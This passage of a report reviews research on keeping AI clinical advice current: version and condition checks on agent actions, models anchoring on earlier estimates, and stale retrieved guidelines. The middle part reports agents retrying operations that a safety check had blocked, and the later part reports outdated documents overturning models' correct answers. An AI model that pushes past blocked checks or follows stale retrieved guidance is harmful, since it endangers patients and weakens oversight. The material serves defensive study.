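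One operation turns a snapshot, which is a saved copy of some data, into the official version. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation and that its record is at version 17. The three checks respond differently to later events.

| Change before the operation takes effect | Check for any change in the system | Version check on the record | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation; the record moves to version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
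| An audit counter advances; the record moves to version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone writes a monitoring note elsewhere; the record stays at version 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The main test ran on a real database with scripted agents that always proposed the correct operation. Each of the three checks was tested on 1,600 harmful changes and 1,600 harmless ones. Without a check, every harmful change led to an unsafe write, and all three checks stopped every unsafe write. After harmless changes, the check for any change blocked 100 percent of writes, the version check blocked 80 percent and the condition check blocked none.

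The 80 percent follows from the design of the test, because 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes touched the record that the agent had read. In a second test, sixteen programs changed records at random times while the agents worked. The version check needlessly blocked 4.8 percent of all attempts when 10 percent of the changes were harmless, and 45.5 percent when 70 percent were harmless. With 70 percent harmless changes, the agents safely completed 77.8 percent of their attempts with the condition check, 33.5 percent with the version check and 3.5 percent with the check for any change.

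Probably well over 70 percent of changes to a patient's chart are harmless, since most new entries are routine. A hospital that blocked or withdrew advice every time the chart changed would lose most of its good advice within hours.

### Hazards that nobody listed

The condition check did worse on five further hazards that its conditions did not cover, letting the operation through in every trial. The hazards were a new job that had started using the file the agent was about to delete, an expired approval for an access request, a newer snapshot that someone had already made official, another program that was already replacing the same password, and a computing quota that had run out.

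The two cruder checks caught three of the five changes, because those three advanced the version of the record that the agent had read. They missed the new use of the file and the exhausted quota because the database kept those facts in other tables, and changes to them updated neither the record's version nor the system-wide counter.

Advice B has the same weakness, because its record leaves out kidney function. If the patient's kidneys began to fail, a condition check would still pass, but a version check on her laboratory results would detect the new entry. Neither check would detect an interacting drug prescribed at another clinic whose records were on a different system.

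Adding the missing condition did not fully solve the problem when the fact to be checked was in another table. Zheng and colleagues extended the rule for deleting a file to also check whether any job was using it. The new rule stopped all 100 deletions when the job was already on record, but none of 100 when the job was registering at the same moment, because the check read the table as it was before the job was added. The deletions stopped only when the researchers made both programs wait for the same lock, which added about 0.2 milliseconds. A hospital whose pharmacy and wards use separate systems would need similar coordination, and copying the medication list from one to the other every hour would not provide it. In another test, a check that read an outdated copy of the permissions missed every recent revocation.

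The harm from an unnecessary check depends on what the software does next. In these experiments, a failed version check stopped a useful operation. In a hospital, it could start a silent re-evaluation, which uses some computing and leaves the advice in place if it still holds. Version checks are therefore reasonable triggers for a few important records, such as the medication list, allergies and kidney results, even though a failed check is a poor reason to withdraw advice. Lyu and colleagues similarly treat a changed version as a reason to inspect an action, not to discard it.

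### Recording the version that the AI saw

A version check compares the record's current version with the one the AI read, so it needs a reliable account of which version that was. Zheng and colleagues tried having the model state the version in its proposal and having the system note the version when it supplied the data. Across 3,456 proposals from three small language models, the check allowed unsafe writes in 4.9 percent of decisions when it relied on the model's statement and in none when it relied on the system's note.

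The failure happens when a model miscopies the version number and the record later reaches the number it wrote. Suppose the model reads version 17 but writes 18. Another program then marks the snapshot as failing validation, which moves the record to version 18. The numbers now match, so the check passes and the agent promotes a bad snapshot. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong version in 43.7 percent of its proposals, and 14.7 percent of its decisions were unsafe. The other two models usually copied the number correctly, and at most 1.1 percent of each model's decisions were unsafe.

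Larger models would probably make fewer copying errors, but the hospital's software already has a record of which results it sent to the model, so the model doesn't need to list them. The same applies to the time of a blood test. If the model was given the 6 a.m. potassium result and wrote "latest potassium" in its note, a later reader or program could take this to mean the noon result.

### The last check before acting

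Even a correct check can become outdated if there is a delay before the action. Computer scientists call this the gap between the time of check and the time of use. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, reviewed 66 office, banking and travel tasks for AI agents and found that 56 contained a possible gap. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53. Combining the check and the action into a single step cut the average delay from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

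One arrangement tested by Zheng and colleagues checked the right conditions and then wrote to the database as a separate step. When a harmful change fell between the check and the write, the arrangement failed every time, as it would have with no check. When changes came at random, at most 0.2 percent of writes were unsafe, because the gap between the two steps lasted only a fraction of a millisecond. On a ward, however, hours can pass between a check and the action.

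Suppose that at 9 a.m. on day 2 the AI recommends restarting spironolactone at a low dose, based on the potassium of 4.6 and an earlier kidney test. A doctor drafts the order and leaves for rounds. At 11:00 a new result shows that the patient's kidneys are failing, and at 11:30 the doctor comes back to sign. CDS Hooks, a standard that lets health records call outside decision-support software, includes a suitable event called *order-sign*, which occurs when a clinician is ready to sign and the order is still a draft. The software can then test the conditions against the 11:00 result and warn the doctor before the order goes through.

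After the prescription is signed, the nurse may give the first tablet that evening and more on later days. Drugs that can quickly become dangerous should have a second check at the bedside, when the nurse scans the tablet before giving it.

Accepting the AI's suggestion also needs a check. The CDS Hooks standard lets services return a suggestion with a button that fills in the proposed change. In 2018, project contributor dennispatterson pointed out in *Issue #452* that these suggestions carried no version number for the record they would change. If someone else updated the record before the clinician clicked, the suggestion could overwrite the newer information. Any hospital using such buttons should find out whether its system now prevents this.

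When an AI agent's action fails the last check, the explanation the software gives affects whether the agent tries again. Zheng and colleagues blocked 1,839 unsafe operations and gave the agents different explanations. Agents that were told only that the version had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, tried the operation again 48.2 percent of the time. With the same explanation and current data, the rate was 26.6 percent. It fell to 5.2 percent when the message also said that a safety condition had failed, and to 1.6 percent when it named the condition and the value. The software still has to block the remaining retries.

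### Combining the checks

No single check covers everything, so a hospital needs at least three.

| Check | When it runs | What it is for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition check | When a listed fact changes | Known reasons for the advice | Facts that nobody listed or measured |
| Time limit | When the advice reaches a set age | Unlisted facts and results that never arrive | Anything that happens before the limit |
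| Last check | When someone signs, dispenses or gives a treatment | Changes since the previous check | Advice that continues without anyone acting |

Lyu and colleagues treat notices of change only as early warnings and rely on the last check for safety. Their agents act at a definite moment, when the refund goes out, but much hospital advice has no such moment. Once a doctor has withheld spironolactone, the patient stays off it without anyone signing an order or giving a dose, so no last check will run on advice A. Advice B continues after discharge each time the patient takes a tablet at home. The safety of standing advice like this depends entirely on the trigger and the time limit. If the trigger fails, the advice stays wrong until the limit runs out.

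The last check, just before the action, is much more useful for advice to start something. It can also be stricter than the trigger because it runs once per action rather than every time a result comes in. For instance, before a nurse gives a dose of a restarted drug, the software can recheck every listed condition and confirm that the kidney result is recent.

### Where patients differ from databases

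Nobody seems to have run the comparison by Zheng and colleagues on patient records. The results would probably fall in the same order there, because charts contain so many changes that are irrelevant to a given recommendation. Their finding of no unsafe writes is much less likely to hold.

A database entry determines whether a snapshot counts as having passed validation, and software can lock that entry while it acts. A potassium result of 5.8, however, describes a blood sample. The patient's potassium can fall over the next day while the record stays unchanged, and locking the record can't prevent that. If a condition check finds "potassium 5.8" this morning, it confirms only that nobody has filed a newer result.

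At the rate estimated from the Dutch alerts, nearly half of potassium advice lapses within a day, so a condition check that relies on yesterday's sample could approve much stale advice without detecting an error. The condition should therefore include the age of the measurement, for example "potassium above 5.5 in a sample taken within the past 12 hours". If the sample is older than that, the check should return "unknown" rather than "still true". Lyu and colleagues block an action when its critical conditions can't be verified. In a hospital, it is often better to order the test and follow the default for that kind of advice on whether to continue treatment in the meantime.

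Event-triggered control has a similar limitation because it assumes that sensors measure continuously. Heart rate and oxygen monitors in intensive care come close to this, but a change in potassium can trigger a new check only if someone draws blood. Without a new sample, the absence of a trigger doesn't show whether the patient is stable or getting worse.

The 2012 tutorial's other method, *self-triggered control*, fits blood tests better. The controller uses its latest measurement and a model of the machine to calculate when it will next need to measure, and does not monitor anything until then. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient's potassium could rise by at most 0.3 a day after restarting spironolactone. A patient at 4.6 would take at least three days to reach 5.5, so the next test could wait until day 3 after the restart. A patient at 5.3 could reach 5.5 in 16 hours and would need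 a test the next morning. Each new result would set the date of the next test and the time limit on any advice that depends on that result.

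## Making sure the AI revises its answer correctly

When a trigger or a time limit starts a new check, something has to work out the advice again. Ordinary software can do this for a fixed rule such as advice A's potassium threshold, but advice that weighs many facts usually goes back to the language model that gave it. The check helps only if the model changes advice that is out of date and keeps advice that still holds. On day 2, when the invented patient's potassium has fallen to 4.6, the model should drop advice A and keep advice B.

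The hospital also has to decide what the model reads before it answers. By day 2 the chart contains the model's own advice from day 0, which can affect the new answer.

### How an earlier estimate affects the next one

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) measured this effect using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. Half later went onto a ventilator, and the other half, matched on age, sex and type of unit, did not. A language model read a summary of each patient's vital signs and blood tests at up to four points in the first 24 hours, and each time estimated the risk of ventilation within the next day. From the second point on, the researchers ran the model twice, once with only the patient's data and once with its previous estimate added, which gave 4,580 pairs of estimates.

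With the main model, Qwen3-8B, adding the earlier estimate increased the error in 46 percent of pairs, reduced it in 30 percent and made no difference in the rest. On average, it increased the error by 3.6 percentage points. The results were almost the same in a second set of 2,000 intensive-care stays, where the model predicted the need for drugs that raise blood pressure.

Zeng and Zhang repeated the ventilator test on eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. The average error rose in all eight, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. It rose less in larger versions of Qwen and Mistral, but not in larger versions of MedGemma, a model family adapted for medicine.

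These models were already poor at the task. The main model's AUROC was 0.545, barely better than chance. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimate and what happened, was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering "50 percent". The earlier estimate also raised the new one by 9.5 points on average. At most half of these estimates came within a day of ventilation, so any general increase would tend to raise the error more often than lower it.

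Zeng and Zhang's experiment avoids that problem by keeping the patient's data fixed and changing only the earlier estimate, which was set to 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. Moving it from 10 to 90 percent raised the new estimate by 26 points on average. The earlier estimate could add little, since each summary already covered the patient's whole time in intensive care. This differs from a colleague's earlier estimate, which a doctor might reasonably give some weight because the colleague may have noticed something that the data leave out.

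The relationship was roughly

new estimate = *b* + 0.305 × earlier estimate

where *b* depends on the current data. If this held at every check, mistakes would fade quickly. An error of 40 points would leave about 12 points in the next estimate, 4 in the one after and 1 in the third. Advice such as "withhold spironolactone" may not fade like this because it is all or nothing. If the earlier answer tips the model into repeating "withhold" at one check, the next check starts from the same word.

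### Worsening counts for more than improvement

The researchers also edited the patients' breathing measurements to make them look better or worse by equal amounts, while keeping the earlier estimate the same.

| Size of the edit | Rise in estimated risk when worse | Fall in estimated risk when better |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16 points | 12 points |
| Moderate | 31 points | 19 points |
| Strong | 45 points | 26 points |

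The main model's estimate nearly always moved in the right direction, and it hardly moved when the added information was neutral or repeated what the model already had. The columns differ partly because an estimate of 20 percent can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. When Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, the model responded slightly more to subtle improvement than to subtle worsening, but it still responded more to worsening when the edits were moderate or strong.

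In intensive care, some bias toward caution may be useful. But it could do harm with advice A, because that advice goes out of date when the patient gets better. A model that gave too little weight to her lower potassium would keep her off a drug she needs.

### A remedy that mostly recomputes

Two prompts each reduced the influence of the model's earlier estimate by a little over one point, but neither made its new estimates more accurate. One told the model to assess the current evidence first. The other warned that the earlier estimate might be wrong or outdated, and it made the new estimates slightly worse.

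Zeng and Zhang then tried a rule that works outside the model, which they call Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update. It has four steps:

1. Get one estimate from the current data alone and another that also uses the earlier estimate.
2. Note whether the earlier estimate pushed the answer up or down.
3. Score whether the patient's breathing has improved or worsened, using seven measurements such as oxygen level and breathing rate.
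4. If the push and the measurements point the same way, keep the estimate that used the earlier one. Otherwise use the one from current data alone.

The researchers tried three versions of the rule, which required a net score of at least one, two or three in the direction of the push. With a minimum of two, the rule kept the history-based estimate in only 5.6 percent of cases. Among the kept estimates that differed in accuracy from the fresh ones, 47 percent were worse, compared with 60 percent when the model always used its history. When the same number of estimates were kept at random, 60 percent were still worse, so the rule selected better ones. A minimum of three lowered the share to 42 percent but kept the history-based estimate in only 1.7 percent of cases.

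The rule therefore recomputes from scratch about 94 percent of the time, and overall it was no more accurate than doing so every time. Always leaving out the earlier estimate would have worked just as well for a hospital and needed one answer per check instead of two. The rule's other idea is still useful, which is to have software check whether a measured change in the patient supports a change in the advice, without asking the model to judge its own consistency.

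### When a fresh answer is still wrong

Removing the old answer does not help a model that handles the evidence badly. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on triage, which means deciding how urgently an emergency department patient needs care. The models read a conversation between a nurse and a patient up to each of five successive points and rated the urgency from 1 to 5 each time.

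The researchers scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and large mistakes lower the score more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when they received a complete written record. They scored lower at every point when they received the conversations instead, and receiving more of a conversation did not reliably help. Turning on step-by-step reasoning slightly raised the score of one of the smaller models and did not help the larger ones.

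The answer depended mostly on the first four turns, in which the patient explained the reason for coming. Deleting those turns changed the results, while deleting later ones made almost no difference. When Srirag and colleagues moved the opening to the end, the scores recovered as soon as it appeared. This suggests that the models relied on the complaint's content and not only its position.

Three experienced clinicians read 50 of the same conversations and could choose when to commit to a level. They usually waited longer than the models and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30, so the conversations contained enough information for a good decision. An AI wrote these 50 conversations, but the models also failed to improve with more evidence on another 50 that clinicians wrote.

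Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, studied diagnosis in a similar way. The main experiment used 181 written cases that the model, DeepSeek V3.2, could diagnose when it had all the facts. In the experiment, the model started with only the patient's opening description and requested up to six more pieces of information, one at a time. After each request, the model made a diagnosis in a new call that included the facts collected so far but not the previous diagnosis. Of 630 steps that began with a wrong diagnosis, 572 (91 percent) also ended with one.

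In nearly half of those steps, the model had received nothing new, because its request repeated an earlier one or matched nothing in the case. Ling separated the remaining steps by how useful the new fact was. The model itself ranked the facts by usefulness, after reading the complete case without the correct diagnosis.

| What the last request produced | Steps that stayed wrong |
|---|---|
| No new fact | 300 of 300 |
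| Any new fact | 272 of 330 (82%) |
| The most useful fact | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| The second or third most useful fact | 33 of 53 (62%) |
| The fourth to sixth most useful fact | 58 of 68 (85%) |

The 91 percent thus largely reflects a failure to find good evidence. In one case, a young man had a painful, swollen finger. The model never obtained the information that the finger had caught in another player's jersey or that he couldn't bend its end joint, and it diagnosed an infection instead of a torn tendon.

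However, good evidence did not always correct the model's answer. Ling took 114 cases that were still wrong after three requests and added the most useful fact that the model had missed. This corrected 19 diagnoses, while adding a different fact from the same case corrected 6.

When advice is re-evaluated, software should give the model the current values of the facts listed in the dependency record, rather than rely on the model to look for what has changed. For advice B, the software should supply the culture report with its antibiotic sensitivities, not just access to the chart. If the report shows resistance, the software withdraws advice B by itself, and the model is needed only to help a doctor choose a replacement.

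### Answers that change without new evidence

Recomputing can also make a right answer wrong, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. In another of Ling's experiments, the model diagnosed the same cases again from unchanged evidence, at the setting meant to minimize random variation. In about 11 percent of cases, a right answer became wrong or a wrong one became right. The wording changed much more often, and only 42 percent of repeats gave the diagnosis in exactly the same words.

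If advice varied as much, about three of a ward's 30 recommendations would change for no reason each time the software rechecked them. Difficult diagnoses probably vary more than simple drug advice, but even a much lower rate would add up over many checks. Comparing the text of the old and new answers would make the problem worse, because many differences would be only in the wording. The software should instead compare the recommended action, drug and dose.

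Running the model three times and taking the majority answer would reduce a 10 percent chance of a stray answer to about 3 percent, if the errors were independent. A precaution that takes less compute is to skip the model when the condition check shows that nothing relevant has changed and the time limit has not passed.

### Judging how much time has passed

A model may also need to decide whether the information it has is recent enough to use. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,864 conversations in which an AI agent had used a tool, for instance to look something up. The user then asked a question that the earlier information might or might not still answer. The conversations covered slow-changing subjects such as regulations and fast-changing ones such as stock prices, and each had three versions with different delays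 before the last question.

At least five people judged whether the agent should use a tool again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which people clearly agreed. A model's score on this test, TicToc, is the average of two percentages: how often it used a tool when people thought it should, and how often it answered directly when people thought that was better. A model that always used a tool would get 100 percent on the first and 0 on the second, for a score of 50, the same as guessing.

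None of the 18 models did much better than 55 percent without timestamps, which is unsurprising since they couldn't tell how long the user had waited. Even with a timestamp on every message, none exceeded 65 percent. Most models used tools more often whether or not the delay mattered, when they should have done so only where it did. They also used tools more in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, so they may have been treating the number of messages as a measure of time. Giving them the elapsed time directly made little difference.

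A general reminder to consider the time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Extra training on part of the dataset greatly improved open models of up to 8 billion parameters, so models can learn to take time into account better. All 18 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher. The test also measures agreement with people's preferences, not whether the old information had changed.

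A hospital can avoid relying on the model to infer from two timestamps that a potassium result is too old. If the condition check includes the sample's age, software calculates that age from the timestamps.

### Outdated guidelines and notes

A model's medical knowledge can also be out of date, although medical practice usually changes more slowly than a hospital patient's condition. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points where a newer guideline had replaced an older one. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71 percent of the time and the outdated one 15 percent. Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the date when the model's training data ended, so a hospital can't assume the model's knowledge is reliable for everything before that date.

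The usual remedy is to have the model look up documents before it answers. In tests by Guan and colleagues, one set of search tools raised GPT-5's score by 5.6 points and another lowered it by 3.2. In one failure, the model retrieved the right guideline along with other documents that appeared to conflict with it.

The document may be out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, 87 of them in medicine. One example is the guidance on routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump well. The researchers first asked the model each question without a document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with one genuine but outdated document.

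GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly by itself, but it got 74 of those wrong when given the outdated document. In law, software and online platform rules, 16 of its 79 correct answers became wrong with the document added, so the medical result does not apply to every subject.

The GPT-5.5 result comes from tests whose prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. In a separate comparison, adding this instruction raised the share of correct medical answers that outdated documents overturned from 37 to 75 percent for a small Qwen model and from 30 to 66 percent for a small Llama model. A hospital that tells its AI system to follow the local guideline is giving much the same instruction, so it needs to make sure the guideline is current.

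Telling a model to distrust documents would lead it to disregard current ones too. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the Qwen and Llama models up-to-date medical documents and told them to follow these, the models gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions. Recognizing that a document is outdated also isn't enough to stop a model from following it. When asked directly, the small Llama model labeled all 87 outdated documents as superseded, although it also mislabeled 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated documents, it still got wrong 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without them.

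### Stating when guidance stops applying

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates could solve the problem. For each of 50 changes in guidance, they gave the models the same old document and question on two dates, one before the change and one after. A model that handled time correctly would choose the old answer on the first date and the new answer on the second.

| Information about time | Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly | Llama 3.1 70B switched correctly |
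|---|---|---|
| Dates only | 6 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| A sentence stating when the guidance stopped applying | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| The same information in a small table | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The poor result with dates alone is partly understandable, because a guideline's publication date does not show whether anything has replaced it. A guideline from 2018 may still be in force in 2026. When the end date was stated, the model only had to compare two dates. Smaller versions of the same models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, improved much less, so the method seems to need a fairly capable model.

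Favoring newer documents in the search is a weaker remedy. When the dates were correct, it cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in medicine and law. It helped little when dates were missing. When they were wrong, the search never selected the current document. An end date is also useful only if somebody adds it. For a guideline, this means updating the hospital's copy on the day a replacement appears.

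Advice from an AI system has an advantage here, because the system can state the conditions when it gives the advice. Advice A could read:

"Withhold spironolactone while potassium is above 5.5. This recommendation is based on a potassium of 5.8 at 6 a.m. on day 0 and should not be used after 8 a.m. on day 1 without a new potassium result."

Ahmed and colleagues tested end dates, not clinical conditions such as a potassium level, but they found that the parts of the models that handled end dates also helped compare ordinary numbers with a threshold. Large models might therefore apply the potassium condition just as well, but a hospital would need to test this.

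### Which models the researchers tested

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Zeng and Zhang | Eight open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters; the experiments on changed evidence and remedies used only Qwen3-8B |
| Srirag and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, two Gemma 4 models and two Qwen 3.5 models |
| Ling | DeepSeek V3.2 for the results above; GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GLM 5.2 in a smaller comparison |
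| Cheng and colleagues | 18 models from 2025 or earlier, including o3 and o4-mini |
| Guan and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and 12 others |
| Ahmed and colleagues | GPT-5.5, GPT-4o, a Claude model, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 for outdated documents; only Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 for stated end dates |

*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the stronger models released since, including Claude Opus 5, in simulated online consultations. The best model passed all three parts of the test (clinical decisions, communication and use of tools) in 23.4 percent of cases. No new medical test results arrive during these consultations, so the scores don't measure how well the models revise their advice. Claude Opus 5 was among the best at clinical decisions, but its overall score was low because it did poorly on tools. These include tools for recording orders and follow-up plans, so a model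 that reaches the right new advice may still fail to record it correctly.

Newer models may well have fewer of these problems, but the results so far don't support assuming they have none. Larger models were much better at using a stated end date, but they were not consistently less influenced by an earlier estimate. GPT-5.5 had good medical knowledge but also a strong tendency to follow an outdated document.

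### Choosing what to show the model

Recomputing the answer without using the old one is the best-supported default for a re-evaluation. This keeps the earlier estimate from influencing the new one, and the more elaborate rule that Zeng and Zhang tested was no more accurate overall.

The model may still need some history, for instance to apply a rule with two thresholds. The software can supply it as dated facts, such as "spironolactone withheld since day 0, potassium then 5.8", without the model's earlier recommendation.

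Another option is to show the model the old answer and ask for a reason before it changes anything. None of these studies tested exactly that instruction, but Zeng and Zhang tried the two closest prompts, and neither improved accuracy. Asking for a reason to change also makes the old advice the default, which is a poor choice when the purpose of the check is to find out whether that advice has expired. The experiments on deleted facts and hidden hints also showed that the reasons models give are unreliable guides to what affected their answers. If a hospital wants a reason for every change, its software should look for one in the data.

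Writing the expiry condition into the text also helps when a doctor has copied advice A into a progress note, where the software can no longer recognize it as the AI's own work. The model will then treat its old advice as a colleague's. If the condition and time limit are part of the sentence, they are likely to be copied with it, and both the model and the next doctor can identify the advice as expired.

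A hospital can combine recomputing with written expiry conditions. For the check on advice A on day 2, the software might prepare the model's reading like this:

| Item in the chart | What the software does with it |
|---|---|
| Potassium of 4.6, taken two hours ago | Includes it, with its age |
| Potassium of 5.8 on day 0 | Includes it as an earlier result |
| Spironolactone withheld since day 0 | Includes it as a fact about her treatment |
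| The AI's own advice to withhold it | Leaves it out |
| A doctor's note that repeats the advice | Includes it, marked as expired |
| The 2021 heart failure guideline | Replaces it with the 2026 version |

The software then compares the new recommendation with the old one. If the model now suggests restarting spironolactone at a low dose, the fall in potassium supports the change, and the suggestion can go to the doctor for a decision. If the model instead suggests stopping the antibiotic in advice B, with no new fact to support it, the software should run the check again, because the suggestion may have been a one-off error. If the model keeps suggesting it, a clinician should look at the case, because the advice from day 0 may have been wrong from the start.

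## Deciding whom to interrupt when advice changes

Software can recheck advice whenever new data arrive, but it needs a much stricter rule for messaging clinicians, because each message takes their attention. To set that rule, a hospital has to know how much an interruption disrupts clinicians' work and how often it changes what happens to the patient.

### What override rates measure

Ancker and colleagues quote earlier research showing that clinicians override between 49 and 96 percent of alerts. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of drug interaction warnings and found an average override rate of 79.8 percent.

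Many of those overrides are good decisions. A doctor may know about an interaction and plan to monitor the patient for it. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 percent to more than 90 percent. This range probably reflects differences in how researchers judged the overrides as well as differences between the alerts.

An override rate is also a poor measure of alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure fatigue. They argue that fatigue should raise override rates for every type of alert, so if doctors mostly dismiss one type, the problem may be that alert's design. They propose measuring fatigue as a large, lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known baseline. A hospital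 that wants to detect fatigue this way has to start measuring before it adds AI messages.

### Repeated and irrelevant alerts

Ancker and colleagues looked for the causes of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccines, and accepted 19 percent of them. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

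Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. If that relationship is causal, going from three reminders per visit to five would cut the acceptance rate roughly in half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

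These results fit overload better than desensitization. The researchers also followed six new reminders from their launch and found no steady decline in acceptance. However, they cite another study in which responses to a recruiting alert for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit the overload account. The researchers compared clinicians with one another and did not change anyone's alerts, so some unmeasured difference between clinicians may explain part of the pattern.

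An interruptive alert can work well when it tells the prescriber something new. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, studied 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Prescribers accepted 96.1 percent of the alerts for patients who had never taken these drugs, but 25.1 percent for patients who had a prescription from roughly the past year. If a patient has taken the drug for months without trouble, the doctor has a reason to discount the warning.

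The 96.1 percent is partly a result of the alert's design, which removed the painkiller by default. In most cases involving new patients, the prescriber let the alert remove it and didn't order a replacement. Even so, the gap between the two groups is a good argument against alerting clinicians each time software rechecks advice and gets the same answer, since they have already seen that answer.

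### Interruptions and drug errors

An alert may also interrupt its reader's work. In *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2010) watched 98 nurses at two Sydney hospitals prepare and give 4,271 doses. Each interruption was associated with a 12.7 percent increase in clinical errors, such as giving the wrong dose. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3 percent without interruptions and 4.7 percent with four.

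The raw counts are less clear. Nurses made at least one clinical error in 25.3 percent of the doses they gave without interruption. Subtracting those doses from the totals gives an error rate of 24.7 percent for all interrupted doses. The rate was 38.9 percent for doses with three interruptions, but there were only about 175 of those. Complicated doses may also take longer, which gives more time for both interruptions and mistakes.

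Later studies had different results. *Observational study on medication administration errors at a University Hospital in Brazil* covered 561 doses and linked interruptions to errors of timing and technique. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* found that significantly more nurses made errors when interrupted in a simulated chemotherapy clinic, where researchers could control the interruptions.

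Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021) found no such link in *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, a trial in 29 units of four French hospitals. They randomly assigned some units to have nurses wear a vest asking people not to interrupt them. Error rates were 7.1 percent with the vest and 6.2 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The vest did not reliably reduce interruptions either, so the trial can't show how fewer interruptions would have affected errors.

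Most of these interruptions were not computer alerts. Berdot et al., for example, counted questions from colleagues and relatives, phone calls, noise and missing equipment. The evidence is still strong enough to justify a simple precaution. Software can hold non-urgent messages until the nurse has finished giving drugs, which it can often detect from bedside scanning of tablets.

### What interruptions achieve

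The benefits could be large. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies with 19,580 patients. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, the risk of dying was 19 percent lower with an alert system than without one (risk ratio 0.81, 95 percent interval 0.71 to 0.91). About 14 percent of the patients died overall, so this would mean two or three fewer deaths per 100 patients. Patients in the alert groups were also more likely to get antibiotics on time.

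Only one of the 22 studies was a randomized trial. Many of the others compared patients before and after a hospital introduced its alerts, and sepsis care may have been improving anyway. The risk ratio was 0.78 for electronic alerts and 0.86 for manual ones, such as announcements in the department, but the two intervals overlap widely. The studies also compared having an alert system with having none, so they don't show whether a passive display would have worked as well as a pop-up.

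A preprint on Epic's sepsis model, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, reports an even larger association. After one health system made the scores visible to clinicians, 1.21 percent of inpatients died, while a model trained on earlier patients predicted 1.82 percent. That is a third fewer deaths than predicted, and the alert is unlikely to explain all of the difference because most of the inpatients never had sepsis.

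*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (Chen, Cutrona and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that interruptive alerts get more responses than passive ones. Seven cancer clinics reminded staff to ask patients about smoking, using both a pop-up that appeared when someone opened the chart and a passive list. Staff marked the screening as done in 2,817 visits, 84.7 percent of them through the pop-up and 15.4 percent through the list.

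The comparison was not fair, because staff usually saw the pop-up first and then had little reason to open the list. Staff also marked the screening as done in 55 percent of the visits where the pop-up appeared, but recorded the patient's answers in only 32 percent. In some clinics, they seem to have marked it as done just to get past the pop-up. Postponing the pop-up took as long as completing it, a little under a minute per visit, and it came back ten minutes later.

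Chen and colleagues still advise against switching off the pop-ups, and suggest spacing them further apart or limiting how often they appear in one visit. Their results suggest that when advice changes, a passive notice needs a set time for someone to read it, or it may go unread for days.

### How a silent window works

A score that the computer recalculates every 15 minutes could trigger 96 alerts a day for a patient who stays above the threshold. An 8-hour silent window after each alert limits this to three a day, a 12-hour window to two, and a 24-hour window to one.

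The window only removes repeat alerts about the same patient. Suppose that on a ward of 30 patients, two score above the threshold all day and six others cross it for a single reading. The system would send 198 alerts without a window and 12 with an 8-hour window, but staff would still receive alerts about the same eight patients. If only one of them is developing sepsis, the alerts about the other seven are false alarms with or without the window.

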